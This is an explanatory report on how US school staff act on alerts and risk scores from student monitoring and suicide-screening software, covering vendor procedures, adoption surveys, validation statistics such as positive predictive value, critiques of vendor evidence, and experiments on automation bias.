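# How School Staff Act on Algorithmic Risk Scores: Deference, Liability and Accountability

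## What school risk screening produces and who acts on it

School risk screening uses software to identify students who may drop out, harm themselves or harm others, so that school staff can intervene early. The software estimates risk or detects signs of it, and a counsellor, psychologist, principal or other staff member decides how to respond. RAND, a research institute, interviewed school staff, company representatives and health professionals about the suicide-related tools. It links the tools' adoption in US schools to a rise in youth suicide since 2009 and a shortage of mental health professionals for young people.

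The tools fall into three families, which differ in what they read and in what they hand to staff.

An early warning system predicts dropout or failure from records the school already keeps, such as attendance, grades and discipline. Staff get a risk score, which is a number or colour band showing a student's estimated chance of that outcome. A ninth-grader with a red band is still years from graduation, so a counsellor has time to look into it.

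Content monitoring is the automated scanning of what students write, search for or upload on school accounts and devices. NBCC (2025), which certifies counsellors in the United States, names Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods among the products. Staff get an alert when a student, or something a student wrote, crosses the system's threshold. GoGuardian's example is an alert about a student who searched for how to buy a gun, filed under a category for guns and bombs. Browsing history and screenshots can come with the alert. The person who opens it sees a small piece of the student's behaviour, often from the last few minutes, and has to work out what it means.

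In the third family of tools, students answer questions or type about their problems. Some of these tools are clinical questionnaires in digital form. NBCC describes two, the Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth, which selects from a bank of 72 questions based on the student's earlier answers, and the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose short version has two to six questions. Others are chat applications, in which software scans the conversation for signs of danger. Tools in this family usually produce a severity rating, sometimes with the student's own words attached. The family overlaps with content monitoring, since chat applications also scan free text. Text typed into a state test can also trigger an alert, and the Oregon Department of Education's *Resources and Best Practices for Responding to OSAS Crisis Alerts* explains how schools should respond.

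### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Alongside is a chat application in which students from fourth to twelfth grade talk through everyday troubles with a cartoon llama. The company says more than 200 schools use it, according to EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026). It is a good example because its risk procedure is public. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that ran between January and June 2024. Some of these researchers work for Alongside, so the paper is the vendor's description of its own design, not a test of how well it works.

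A machine learning model screens every free-text entry a student types for mentions of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone, abuse or harassment. Such a model flags an entry when its estimate passes a set threshold. A low threshold catches more students in danger, but also more who are joking or quoting a song. Alongside's model is proprietary, so the vendor chooses the threshold.

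When the model flags a message, the chatbot tells the student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student answers no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to confirm that it was a false alarm. If the student answers yes, the chatbot asks what is happening and offers four options: thoughts of hurting oneself, thoughts of hurting someone else, fear of being hurt, or concern for another person. It then gives a severity questionnaire such as the Columbia scale, refers the student to a crisis line such as 988, and goes through a safety plan with them. At the same time, the software emails and texts the flagged message and the student's answers so far to school staff, and posts them on a dashboard.

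Students also fill in a distress questionnaire when they register and again later. If a student reports having thought of harming themselves, the program skips the confirmation question, matches the user ID to a name and email address, and notifies the school at once.

If the student answers "yes", every step up to the counsellor's phone is automatic, and nobody at the vendor can hold the message back. The student is the first person with any power over the process. If the student answers "no", the case goes to a clinician, who may take up to a day, instead of to the school, which would have heard immediately. A student who is in danger and denies it therefore waits longer for an adult than one who admits it. Cohen and colleagues do not say what the clinician does on finding that the denial was untrue.

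The school's response to an alert depends on the staff member who receives it. Brittani Phillips, a middle school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, told EdSurge about a "severe" alert for an eighth-grader that reached her at about seven in the evening. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to establish what was going on and how vulnerable he was, and she also called the police. The published procedure ends once staff are notified, so the assessment and both calls were left to her. Phillips has also found that some boys type invented accounts of abuse to see whether anyone follows up.

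By February 2026, Phillips had counted 19 severe alerts that school year among 393 active users. Some students had caused several alerts, and the company does not sort alerts by student, so these figures do not show the rate of students at risk.

Other products involve a person earlier. In GoGuardian's round-the-clock service, the vendor's reviewers look at an alert first and start the escalation if they think it needs immediate attention. They can also move it to a different category, and it then shows the label "No Escalation". A badge shows whether they reached a contact at the school. Staff then log what they did (a conversation, a call to a guardian, the start of a response protocol) or assign their own risk level. In the Core version of the product, staff can mark whether the predicted category was correct, which lets them record disagreement. Acting on an alert in Core also stops further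 emails about it, which is convenient but removes a reminder if staff acted hastily.

A district's own rules then decide who may close a case. BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, a school district's proposed policy for the Lightspeed monitoring system, sorts alerts into levels. Low and medium alerts appear on a dashboard and require no action. When the vendor's staff have reviewed a "High" alert, the principal or a designee reads it first at the school and may close it alone if it looks harmless in context, consulting Student Services "if appropriate". The deadline is the end of the school day, or the next school day if the alert arrives out of hours, so a Friday night alert could wait until Monday. "Imminent" alerts, which the vendor may phone through, require an immediate response. Staff find the student if the student is on campus, Student Services starts the crisis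 protocol as the case requires, and police are involved only when needed. The technology department maintains the system but has no role in interpreting alerts.

District procedures and software settings can determine who sees an alert, and whether anyone at the school does. Jordan School District's (2021) decision tree for alerts from Bark, another monitoring product, allows some non-severe alerts to be documented without notifying the school. SchoolAI, a classroom chat tool, lets administrators route each category of alert to the student's teachers, to administrators or to any address they add, so the first person to read about a threat of self-harm may be a subject teacher with no clinical training. Chat for Schools flags such a message and refuses to continue on the topic, but staff receive an alert only if email notifications are on, according to Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student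 Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language*.

### What vendors offer, and how many schools have it

The broadest survey of the monitoring market, *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), is based on what the companies publish about themselves. The researchers searched a database of public procurement records and an index of educational technology, narrowed 169 candidate companies to 14, and saved their websites between February and June 2024. Two coders labelled each site independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

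All 14 companies reported using automated flagging. Ten described it as artificial intelligence, and four did not explain how it works. Six (Bark, Blocksi, GoGuardian, Lightspeed, Linewize and Netsweeper) reported that a human team reviews the automated alerts. Four produced a "wellness" or "risk" score for individual students, much as early warning systems do. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock at any location. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, reported that they contact law enforcement "as needed" after hours, so a vendor's employee may call the police before anyone at the school has assessed the student.

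The figure of six is probably too low for the present market. O'Daffer and colleagues put Gaggle among the companies without human review, but Gaggle says its service combines AI, trained human reviewers and crisis counsellors. A comparison table from GoGuardian lists human review and escalation by phone for both Gaggle and Securly, and GoGuardian has little reason to overstate what its competitors offer. If both companies do use human review, the count is eight of 14. Their websites may have changed since early 2024, or may have been vague at the time. Either way, a school can learn from a website that a company claims to have a review team, but very little about how long a reviewer spends on an alert or how many alerts the team dismisses.

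Estimates of how many schools use such tools depend heavily on the question asked. The newest figure comes from CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of school technology leaders by their professional association, with 607 responses between January and March 2026. Thirty-eight per cent said their district uses AI tools to monitor student safety. The question was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Lightspeed, which sells such tools, was one of the partners that helped with the survey.

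Teachers give a far higher number. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, based on polls from the summer of 2025, 89 per cent of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 said their school monitors students' online activity. That share has been 88 or 89 per cent in each of four school years. Among students, 87 per cent said the same, as did 50 per cent of parents, while another quarter of parents were unsure.

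Both results can be true because the surveys asked about different things. The Center for Democracy & Technology counted any technology that tracks students online, including tools that record login times or let a teacher see students' screens live during a lesson. CoSN asked technology leaders about AI tools for safety in district operations. Its 38 per cent is closer to the share of districts where staff might receive an alert about suicide, although technology leaders may leave out products they do not think of as AI. Around-the-clock monitoring also appears less common in schools than on vendors' websites. Of the teachers whose schools monitor students, 39 per cent said monitoring continues outside school hours, and half said it happens only during school hours.

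The best available figure for early warning systems comes from the same poll, in which 61 per cent of teachers said that their school uses student data to predict such things as who may drop out or who is ready for college. This figure is less precise because the question covered more than dropout scores. Twenty per cent said that their school or district analyses data to predict which students might commit a crime or an act of violence.

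### Terms for being right and being wrong

Four numbers describe how well a screening system's flags match reality. Suppose a school screens 1,000 students, of whom 20 are truly at risk of suicide. The *base rate*, the share of screened students who are at risk, is 2 per cent. *Sensitivity* is the share of at-risk students whom the system flags. If it flags 16 of the 20, sensitivity is 80 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of students not at risk whom the system does not flag. If it leaves 882 of the other 980 unflagged, specificity is 90 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged students who are truly at risk. The system has flagged 16 students correctly and 98 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or about 14 per cent.

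In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If the same software is used on a group in which 10 per cent are at risk, the value rises to about 47 per cent. A counsellor therefore cannot work out from a vendor's claim of "90 per cent accuracy" alone how likely it is that a flagged student is in danger. RAND found that schools also lack data on how accurately the tools detect suicide risk.

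A second set of terms describes how staff respond to flags. *Deference* means following the system's output instead of one's own judgment, whether or not that is justified. It becomes *automation bias* when staff give the output more weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a counsellor knows that about one flag in seven is right but still treats each as near certain. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. For example, an assistant principal sends a girl for a suicide assessment over a line that her drama teacher has already identified as part of the school play. An *omission error* is missing a student at risk because the system raised no flag, as when a counsellor notices that a boy is giving away his belongings but does not follow up because there is no alert.

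An *override* is a decision to depart from what the score or alert suggests. For example, a principal correctly overrides an alert about "how to shoot at night" when she remembers that the student takes photography and closes it. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention after many alerts that needed no action. A counsellor who has opened forty alerts about song lyrics and history essays might skim the next one and miss a goodbye note.

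Staff can act on a false flag, which may subject a student who was never in danger to a suicide assessment or a police visit, or they can dismiss a correct one and leave a student in danger without help. Automation bias makes the first error more likely and alert fatigue the second, and a measure against one can make the other worse. Requiring staff to act on every alert would prevent the principal's sensible override, while encouraging them to trust their own judgment will lead them to dismiss some true alerts. Because an override can be right or wrong, a count of overrides does not show whether staff are using the system well unless someone also finds out which of the flagged students were at risk.

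## Validation studies: how often a flag is right

Schools seldom find out whether a flagged student was at risk. Validation studies try to answer that question by comparing a system's flags with the results of a better method for identifying who was at risk, called the *reference standard*. A tool's *clinical validity* is how well its output matches the condition or outcome it claims to detect, so the reference standard has to measure that condition or outcome.

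### What an alert claims

Suppose a monitoring system flags a ninth-grader who typed "I don't want to be here any more" in a shared document. The alert could mean that the sentence expresses distress, that the student is suicidal now, or that the student will attempt suicide later. Each of these claims needs its own test, though they are easily confused.

Trained people read a text in context to find out whether it expresses distress, since the ninth-grader may have been complaining about detention. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) describes how reviewers for the monitoring product Bark did this, confirming that each severe alert was valid and concerned the student who wrote the text, not a friend or someone else in the conversation. Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure for Alongside in which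 the student's own confirmation replaces this reading.

Establishing whether a student is currently suicidal takes a clinical interview. For example, in *Characterization of Psychopathology in Latin American Adolescents Using a Web-Based Screening Tool*, students at public schools in Chile's Maule region completed questionnaires on a web platform, and psychologists held structured interviews covering 24 psychiatric disorders and suicide risk. The psychologists did not know the questionnaire results, which matters because an interviewer who knows that the software has flagged a student may probe harder and find more. The interview also has to come soon after the questionnaire, since a student's state can change within days.

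To test a prediction, researchers follow flagged and unflagged people for months or years, then check hospital and death records or question them again. Dropout predictions are easier to test because graduation records eventually show whether a flag, such as one based on Wisconsin's dropout scores, was right.

Software that passes one of these tests may fail another. It may recognise despairing language perfectly and still flag a student with a dark sense of humour, or miss a suicidal student who types nothing. Many suicidal students never make an attempt. About 20 per cent of US high school students report having seriously considered suicide and 9 per cent report an attempt, according to figures cited by Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*. A student who was not suicidal when screened can also go on to make an attempt.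 *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* makes this point about established questionnaires such as the Columbia scale, which reflect only a patient's state when answering.

### The same software at different base rates

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 students are at risk and the system's sensitivity is 80 per cent. Raising its specificity from 90 to 95 per cent without changing its sensitivity halves the number of wrong flags, from 98 to 49. Staff then receive 65 flags, of which 16 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 25 per cent.

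At a base rate of 0.2 per cent, two of the 1,000 students are at risk. The system flags 1.6 of them on average, along with about 50 of the other 998, so the positive predictive value falls to about 3 per cent. Staff have nearly as many students to see as before, but only about one in 32 of them is at risk. Half of the flags would be right at this base rate only if specificity rose to about 99.8 per cent with no loss of sensitivity.

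The base rate depends on the outcome being flagged as well as on the school. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts self-harm in the general population at 1.5 per cent a year and suicide at 0.01 per cent. If the system in the example could detect every outcome equally well, which is unlikely, its flags would be right about 80 per cent of the time for students who have seriously considered suicide, about 20 per cent for self-harm in the next year, and about 0.2 per cent for suicide. A vendor could truthfully quote the 80 per cent figure to a school that wanted to know how often the system's predictions of suicide are right.

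### Predicting suicide and self-harm from health records

Spittal and colleagues reviewed how well machine learning predicts suicide and self-harm. They searched eight databases through April 2025 and found 53 usable studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They accepted only suicide and hospital-treated self-harm as outcomes and excluded studies that relied on self-reports. Most of the algorithms used electronic health records, insurance claims or national registers.

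The 53 studies used two designs, and the design greatly affects how accurate the flags appear. In a cohort study, researchers follow a whole population, so the outcome is about as rare as in real life. In a case-control study, they select people who had the outcome and compare them with people who did not, often in similar numbers. One case-control study covered 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47 per cent of whom had the outcome, and 90 per cent of the flags were right. With the same sensitivity (86 per cent) and specificity (92 per cent), only about 18 per cent of flags would be right in a population where 2 per cent had the outcome.

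In the cohort studies of self-harm, pooled sensitivity was 46 per cent and specificity 95 per cent. The algorithms therefore classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves as low risk. Spittal and colleagues reported positive predictive values of 17 per cent for self-harm, 6 per cent for suicide, and 9 per cent for studies that combined the two. Sensitivity was much higher in the case-control studies of self-harm, at 82 per cent.

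Five of the cohorts consisted of children, adolescents and young adults. The results were no better than for adults:

| Young people studied | Outcome predicted | Had the outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US psychiatric inpatients, 12–20 | Self-harm within 90 days | 1.8% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 5.8% |
| US mental health outpatients, 13–17 | Suicide or self-harm within 90 days | 1.4% | 26.5% | 95.3% | 7.2% |
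| US emergency patients, 10–18 | Self-harm within a year | 0.7% | 38.3% | 94.7% | 5.0% |
| Patients of three US hospital systems, 10–24 | Self-harm, over more than a year | 1.2% | 59.1% | 90.0% | 6.8% |
| Swedish mental health outpatients, 9–18 | Suicide or self-harm within a year | 0.6% | 83.7% | 48.0% | 1.0% |

At best, one flag in 14 was right. The people studied were also patients, most of them in psychiatric care, so the same outcomes are probably rarer among students at an ordinary school.

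Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that they are no better than the older paper scales. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their score.

That verdict may be too strict. In one of the studies, the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores accounted for 43 per cent of suicide attempts and 48 per cent of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss also suggests that contacting patients and following them up could be cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17 per cent, if specificity is 95 per cent. They reply that so high a threshold leaves most of the people who need help without it. Both points hold, and for a school the balance depends on what staff do with a flag. It may be worth having a counsellor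 talk privately with 14 students to reach one who needs it, but sending the police to 14 homes is much harder to justify.

The evidence is weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. None of the studies tested school monitoring software. A sentence a student typed tonight is a different kind of evidence from last year's prescriptions, and it may be a better guide to the next few hours. The results still count against a vendor that claims to forecast suicide attempts without showing follow-up data. They apply most directly to the "risk" and "wellness" scores offered by four of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied.

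### Screening every student at a university

A newer study is closer to a school's situation because it screened students in general rather than patients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Screening*, developed a method called Composite Key Conditions from the answers of 8,819 students at two universities in Beijing, then tested it on 22,205 students at a third university.

The method is a set of fixed rules, although the researchers used machine learning to help choose the questions. Students answer 29 items, and the program adds up their average scores for depression, childhood trauma, low self-esteem, psychological pain, psychological strain, and feelings of defeat and entrapment. It flags a student if the total reaches 12 or if any of several yes-or-no facts applies, such as a previous suicide attempt or a parent's suicide. It also flags a student who reports strong suicidal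 thoughts, or slightly weaker ones together with depression. A counsellor can see which rule produced the flag. The researchers also tested conventional machine learning models, which did badly when trained at one university and tested at the other. Some caught nearly every at-risk student but produced a large number of false flags.

| University | Students | At-risk students by the reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
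|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (development) | 2,885 | 47 | 93.6% | 87.9% | about 11% |
| B (second site) | 5,934 | 42 | 83.3% | 91.6% | 6.6% |
| C (external validation) | 22,205 | 22 | 77.3% | 92.3% | about 1% |

The values for A and C follow from the published counts and rates. For A and B together, Liu and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 8.6 per cent. At University C, the method caught 17 of the 22 students identified by the reference standard, but it also flagged about 1,700 others. Specificity was slightly higher at C than at the other two universities, but the positive predictive value was low because the reference standard identified only one student in a thousand.

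At A and B, that standard was a counsellor's judgment that a student belonged in the suicide-risk category, based on suicidal thoughts, plans or earlier attempts. The questionnaire also asks about suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts, so the study partly measures whether students give a counsellor the same answers they gave on it. Agreement between the two is useful for sorting a long list of students, but it is not evidence that the method predicts attempts, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does. University C had no counsellor ratings. Its 22 students were instead those who met the high-risk criteria of the university's internal reporting system.

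Most students never saw a counsellor, and the analysis treated them as not at risk. The counselling centres invited about 20 per cent of students, roughly as many as they could handle, and 506 came. Another 320 assessments came from students who sought help between January and June 2024. At University B, counsellors placed 16 of the invited students in the suicide-risk category, and the method had flagged all 16. Students who sought help added 26 cases, bringing the total to 42, and the method had flagged 19 of the 26. Some at-risk students probably neither received an invitation nor asked for help, so the true sensitivity may be lower than the published figure. The published positive predictive value may be too low, because the analysis counted flagged students who never saw a counsellor as false flags, even if they were in danger.

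The suicide-risk category was not very stable either. At University B, the method missed seven students in that category, and counsellors later moved four of them out of it. The counsellors may have been right, but if only the missed cases are rechecked, the tool will seem better than it is.

### When a false flag points to a real need

A student who does not meet the reference standard may still need help. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, tested this with questionnaires that Norwegian adolescents completed in 1992 and again in 1994. They trained a model on 70 per cent of the sample to identify adolescents who said in 1992 that they had attempted suicide, then applied it to the other 30 per cent. A false positive was someone the model flagged who had reported no attempt.

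By 1994, the flagged adolescents were about three times as likely as the unflagged ones to report a first suicide attempt when the threshold was set for a specificity of 60 per cent, and about seven times as likely when it was set for 97.5 per cent. At higher thresholds, their levels of depression, anxiety, loneliness and suicidal thoughts were also closer to those of adolescents who had already attempted suicide.

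Haghish and colleagues report relative risks, and from these alone a counsellor cannot work out how many of the flagged adolescents made an attempt. In 1994, 156 adolescents reported a first attempt, about 2 per cent of those who answered again and had reported none before. Combined with the relative risks, that rate gives a rough estimate that about one in seven of the false positives at the strictest threshold made a first attempt within two years, and about one in 26 at the loosest. One in seven is a good reason for a conversation, although the other six had reported no attempt at either point.

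The finding depends on conditions that monitoring software often fails to meet. Haghish and colleagues expect false positives to be at risk when a model is accurate, has a high threshold, and draws on many lasting causes of suicidal behaviour. Their model used long questionnaires about mood, family, school, drinking and drug use, and personality, whereas a content alert may be based on a single line of text. If that line comes from a school play, it gives no reason to think the student who typed it is depressed. But a student who writes page after page about feeling worthless, and truthfully tells the counsellor that she is not suicidal, looks much more like the Norwegian false positives.

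Sumner and colleagues used Bark's school data to compare 227 students who had a severe suicide or self-harm alert between July 2019 and May 2020 with 1,135 similar students at the same schools who had none. Earlier alerts about depression, profanity and sexual content were each associated with a higher chance of a later severe alert, even after adjusting for the other kinds of alert. Students with alerts in at least five of eight categories had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had alerts in none. This suggests that a pattern of minor alerts deserves attention, though a single one may not. However, the outcome was also a Bark alert, and a student who writes freely on a school account gives the system more chances to raise every kind of alert. The researchers adjusted for the amount of online activity but not for how openly a student writes, and they had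 no hospital data to show who came to harm.

### Vendors' evidence

The same paper contains a rare published accuracy figure for a monitoring product used in schools. Sumner and colleagues, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Bark itself, report that Bark's classification accuracy was above 90 per cent for all alerts and above 95 per cent for severe suicide and self-harm alerts. These figures measure how well the software classifies text, as judged by trained reviewers.

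"Accuracy" can mislead even for that purpose. It usually means the share of all items, including harmless ones, that a system classifies correctly. If one message in a thousand expresses suicidal intent, a program that never flags anything is 99.9 per cent accurate. A school needs to know what share of alerts were right and what share of dangerous messages the system caught, and the published figure gives neither. Many students may have gone unnoticed. The company said that its tools covered more than five million children, yet the study found only 227 with a severe alert in ten months. The study's criteria may have left some out, and a severe alert requires a statement about an imminent or recent attempt or self-harm. Even so, 227 is a very small share of five million compared with the share of students who report attempts in surveys.

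Another vendor, GoGuardian (2025), announced in September 2025 that youth suicide rates were 26 per cent lower in counties actively using Beacon, its alert system. The figure comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that compared 65 counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 others between 2018 and 2022. The two groups had similar suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 per cent lower in the Beacon counties. The gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for demographic and regional differences.

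The design is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change in Beacon counties) − (change in other counties).

Subtracting one change from the other removes lasting differences between the two groups and the effects of events that affected both alike. The remaining difference is the effect of Beacon only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a strong assumption for the pandemic years. A district that buys suicide monitoring and keeps using it may also have hired counsellors, trained teachers or worked with local clinics, and adjusting for demographics and region does not remove their effects. Youth suicide is also so rare that one or two deaths can change a small county's rate considerably.

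The size of the gap is another reason for caution. To account for all of it, Beacon would have had to prevent about a quarter of the youth suicides otherwise expected in those counties, even though the county rates include young people whose schools do not use Beacon and students who leave no trace of their plans on a school device. An effect that large is not impossible, but it would be remarkable for an alert system. Stronger evidence would have to come from tracing alerts to particular students and their outcomes. County suicide rates also cannot show how often a flag is right.

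The researchers write that causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025) also acknowledged this in a May 2025 blog post, and its explanatory note begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the analysis. By September, the result was being presented as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

GoGuardian also says in the press release that Beacon has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm. According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools and districts about between March 2020 and July 2024. Counting them all as saved assumes that every alert was right, that every student would otherwise have come to harm, and that every school's response worked. GoGuardian also cites the school district in Neosho, Missouri, which had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average before it adopted Beacon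 together with community programmes, and reported no suicides in the four years after. A rate that extreme in one district would probably have fallen anyway, and the community programmes may have helped.

### Accuracy for different groups of students

A tool that is accurate on average can still fail some groups of students. In the American Indian cohort in Spittal and colleagues' review, 1.9 per cent of 16,835 patients of a health service in the southwestern United States harmed themselves within 90 days. Among those the algorithm flagged, the figure was 2.5 per cent, so a flag carried almost no information. Sensitivity was 37 per cent and specificity 72 per cent, compared with 46 and 95 per cent in the pooled cohorts. These results come from one health service with its own records and threshold, so ethnicity may not fully explain them. Even so, a school should not assume that accuracy measured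 elsewhere will hold for its own students.

Comparisons within one system are more informative. In advice to schools on monitoring software, the American Academy of Pediatrics cites Coley and colleagues (2021), who found racial and ethnic disparities in how well models predicted suicide after mental health visits. The academy warns that biased algorithms could produce false positives or false negatives for particular groups of students. The study used patients' records, so it shows that such disparities can occur but does not measure their size in school alerts.

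The evidence on monitoring software concerns what it flags. In an essay for Time in early 2024, researchers who had interviewed school staff and parents cited reports that the software disproportionately flags LGBTQ+ students' searches. They also cited a 2023 study in which such programs flagged searches related to Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Flags on searches like these are plainly false alarms. A higher flag rate for one group is harder to interpret, because that group may include more students at risk.

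Even if a system has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, its flags will be right more often for the group with the higher base rate. Checking whether a tool works equally well for everyone requires measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, which means knowing who was at risk in each. The researchers who used Bark's data could not do this for race because they had no information on students' race or ethnicity, and they had to infer students' sex from first names. In the Beijing study, men made up about two-thirds of the students at University C and about a third at the other two universities, and sensitivity was lowest at C. The different reference standard could explain the lower sensitivity just as well. Liu and colleagues call for separate analyses by group.

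### Testing a product that schools already use

In early 2024, the researchers writing in Time said that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had been at risk, or counted the at-risk students the programs had missed. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics still found too little data to judge how well the tools identify students at risk of suicide. No independent validation of a deployed school monitoring product appears to have been published since, although vendors may hold unpublished results. Neither the county study nor the Bark paper qualifies, because neither checked flagged students against a clinical interview.

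Apps for parents have the same problem. Burke and colleagues surveyed parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, which monitors children's phones, and note that nobody has independently validated its alerts. The company deliberately makes the alerts highly sensitive, so some pick up slang or messages about other people. The survey cannot show how many, because the researchers sought parents who were concerned about their alert. Even so, 73 of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey said the alert had not concerned them. About a third of the 217 concerned parents had learned for the first time that their child might be at risk. Burke and colleagues did not interview the children, so it is unclear which parents judged the risk correctly.

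School logs have a similar limit. Alert counts such as those from Lawrence, Kansas, record how staff classified the alerts they received, but not which students were at risk or which of them the system missed.

In a proper test, clinicians would first interview a sample of flagged students and a sample of unflagged ones within a day or two, without knowing who had been flagged. The unflagged sample would have to be large because so few of those students are at risk. In the example with a 2 per cent base rate, the system leaves 935 of 1,000 students unflagged, and four of them are at risk. Clinicians who interviewed 100 of the 935 would probably find none of the four and might wrongly conclude that the system misses nobody. A useful estimate of sensitivity would take thousands of interviews, or a short questionnaire for everyone followed by interviews with students whose answers cause concern.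 Researchers would then have to follow the students for a year or more to learn whether the alerts predict attempts.

Software can also change while such a study is under way. In summer 2025, GoGuardian upgraded the model Beacon uses to detect threats and violence in searches. The company says the new version reduces false positives, but its announcement includes no figures for either version. A school that relies on a validation study therefore needs to know which version the researchers tested and what threshold they used.

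## Controlled experiments: how people use a risk score

If one flag in seven is right, a counsellor who follows every flag will be wrong six times out of seven. This does not by itself show that she relies on the software too much, because whether she should follow a flag depends on how bad a needless intervention is compared with a missed case. Experiments on over-reliance are easy to misread without that comparison.

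### When following a flag is justified

Let p be the chance that a student is truly at risk, given everything the counsellor knows. If she acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L_false, where L_false is the cost of a needless intervention. If she does nothing, it is p × L_miss, where L_miss is the harm that acting would have prevented. Acting is the better choice when p × L_miss is larger than (1 − p) × L_false, which is the same as

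p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss).

If a miss is 50 times worse than a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The system in the earlier example is well above that, since 14 per cent of its flags are right. Following all of its flags is reasonable if a miss is more than about six times worse than a needless intervention. At University C in Beijing, where about 1 per cent of flags were right, a miss would have to be about 100 times worse to justify following them all.

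The threshold depends on what the counsellor plans to do. If a needless police visit does ten times as much harm as a needless private conversation, a miss is five times as harmful as the visit, and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The same 14 per cent flag justifies the conversation but not the visit. The threshold is also higher for an intervention that often fails, because L_miss counts only the harm the intervention would prevent. If the conversation averts only a fifth of the harm, the ratio of L_miss to the harm of a needless conversation falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. Fear of liability can change how a school weighs the harm of a miss and the harm of a needless intervention.

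Since p reflects everything the counsellor knows, it falls almost to zero once the drama teacher recognises a line from the school play. A high rate of following flags is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. The evidence is stronger if staff follow a flag despite contrary information, or stop looking for students the system has not flagged.

Risk scores may also make officials focus more on reducing risk at the expense of other values, a concern Green and Chen (2020) raise in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants in their experiments on bail and lending became more risk-averse when they saw risk scores. A counsellor affected in the same way would act at a lower level of risk than she otherwise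 would, even if the score told her nothing new about the student.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

To detect automation bias, experimenters give people an aid that is usually right and make it fail on chosen cases. They compare these people's errors on those cases with the errors of people who had no aid. Without the unaided group, nobody can tell how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

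Concern about deference to computer aids began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when to respond. It failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

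On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have spotted each error by glancing at the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent.

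The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. The 1999 paper's abstract stresses that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the finding as a warning about cockpit design. Similarly, school staff using monitoring software might find more at-risk students in total but become worse at noticing a boy who gives away his belongings and types nothing the software can flag.

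*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review focused on health care. Most of the studies it covers found that clinicians performed better overall with computerised decision support, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

Estimates of how often those errors occur vary widely. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the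 suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

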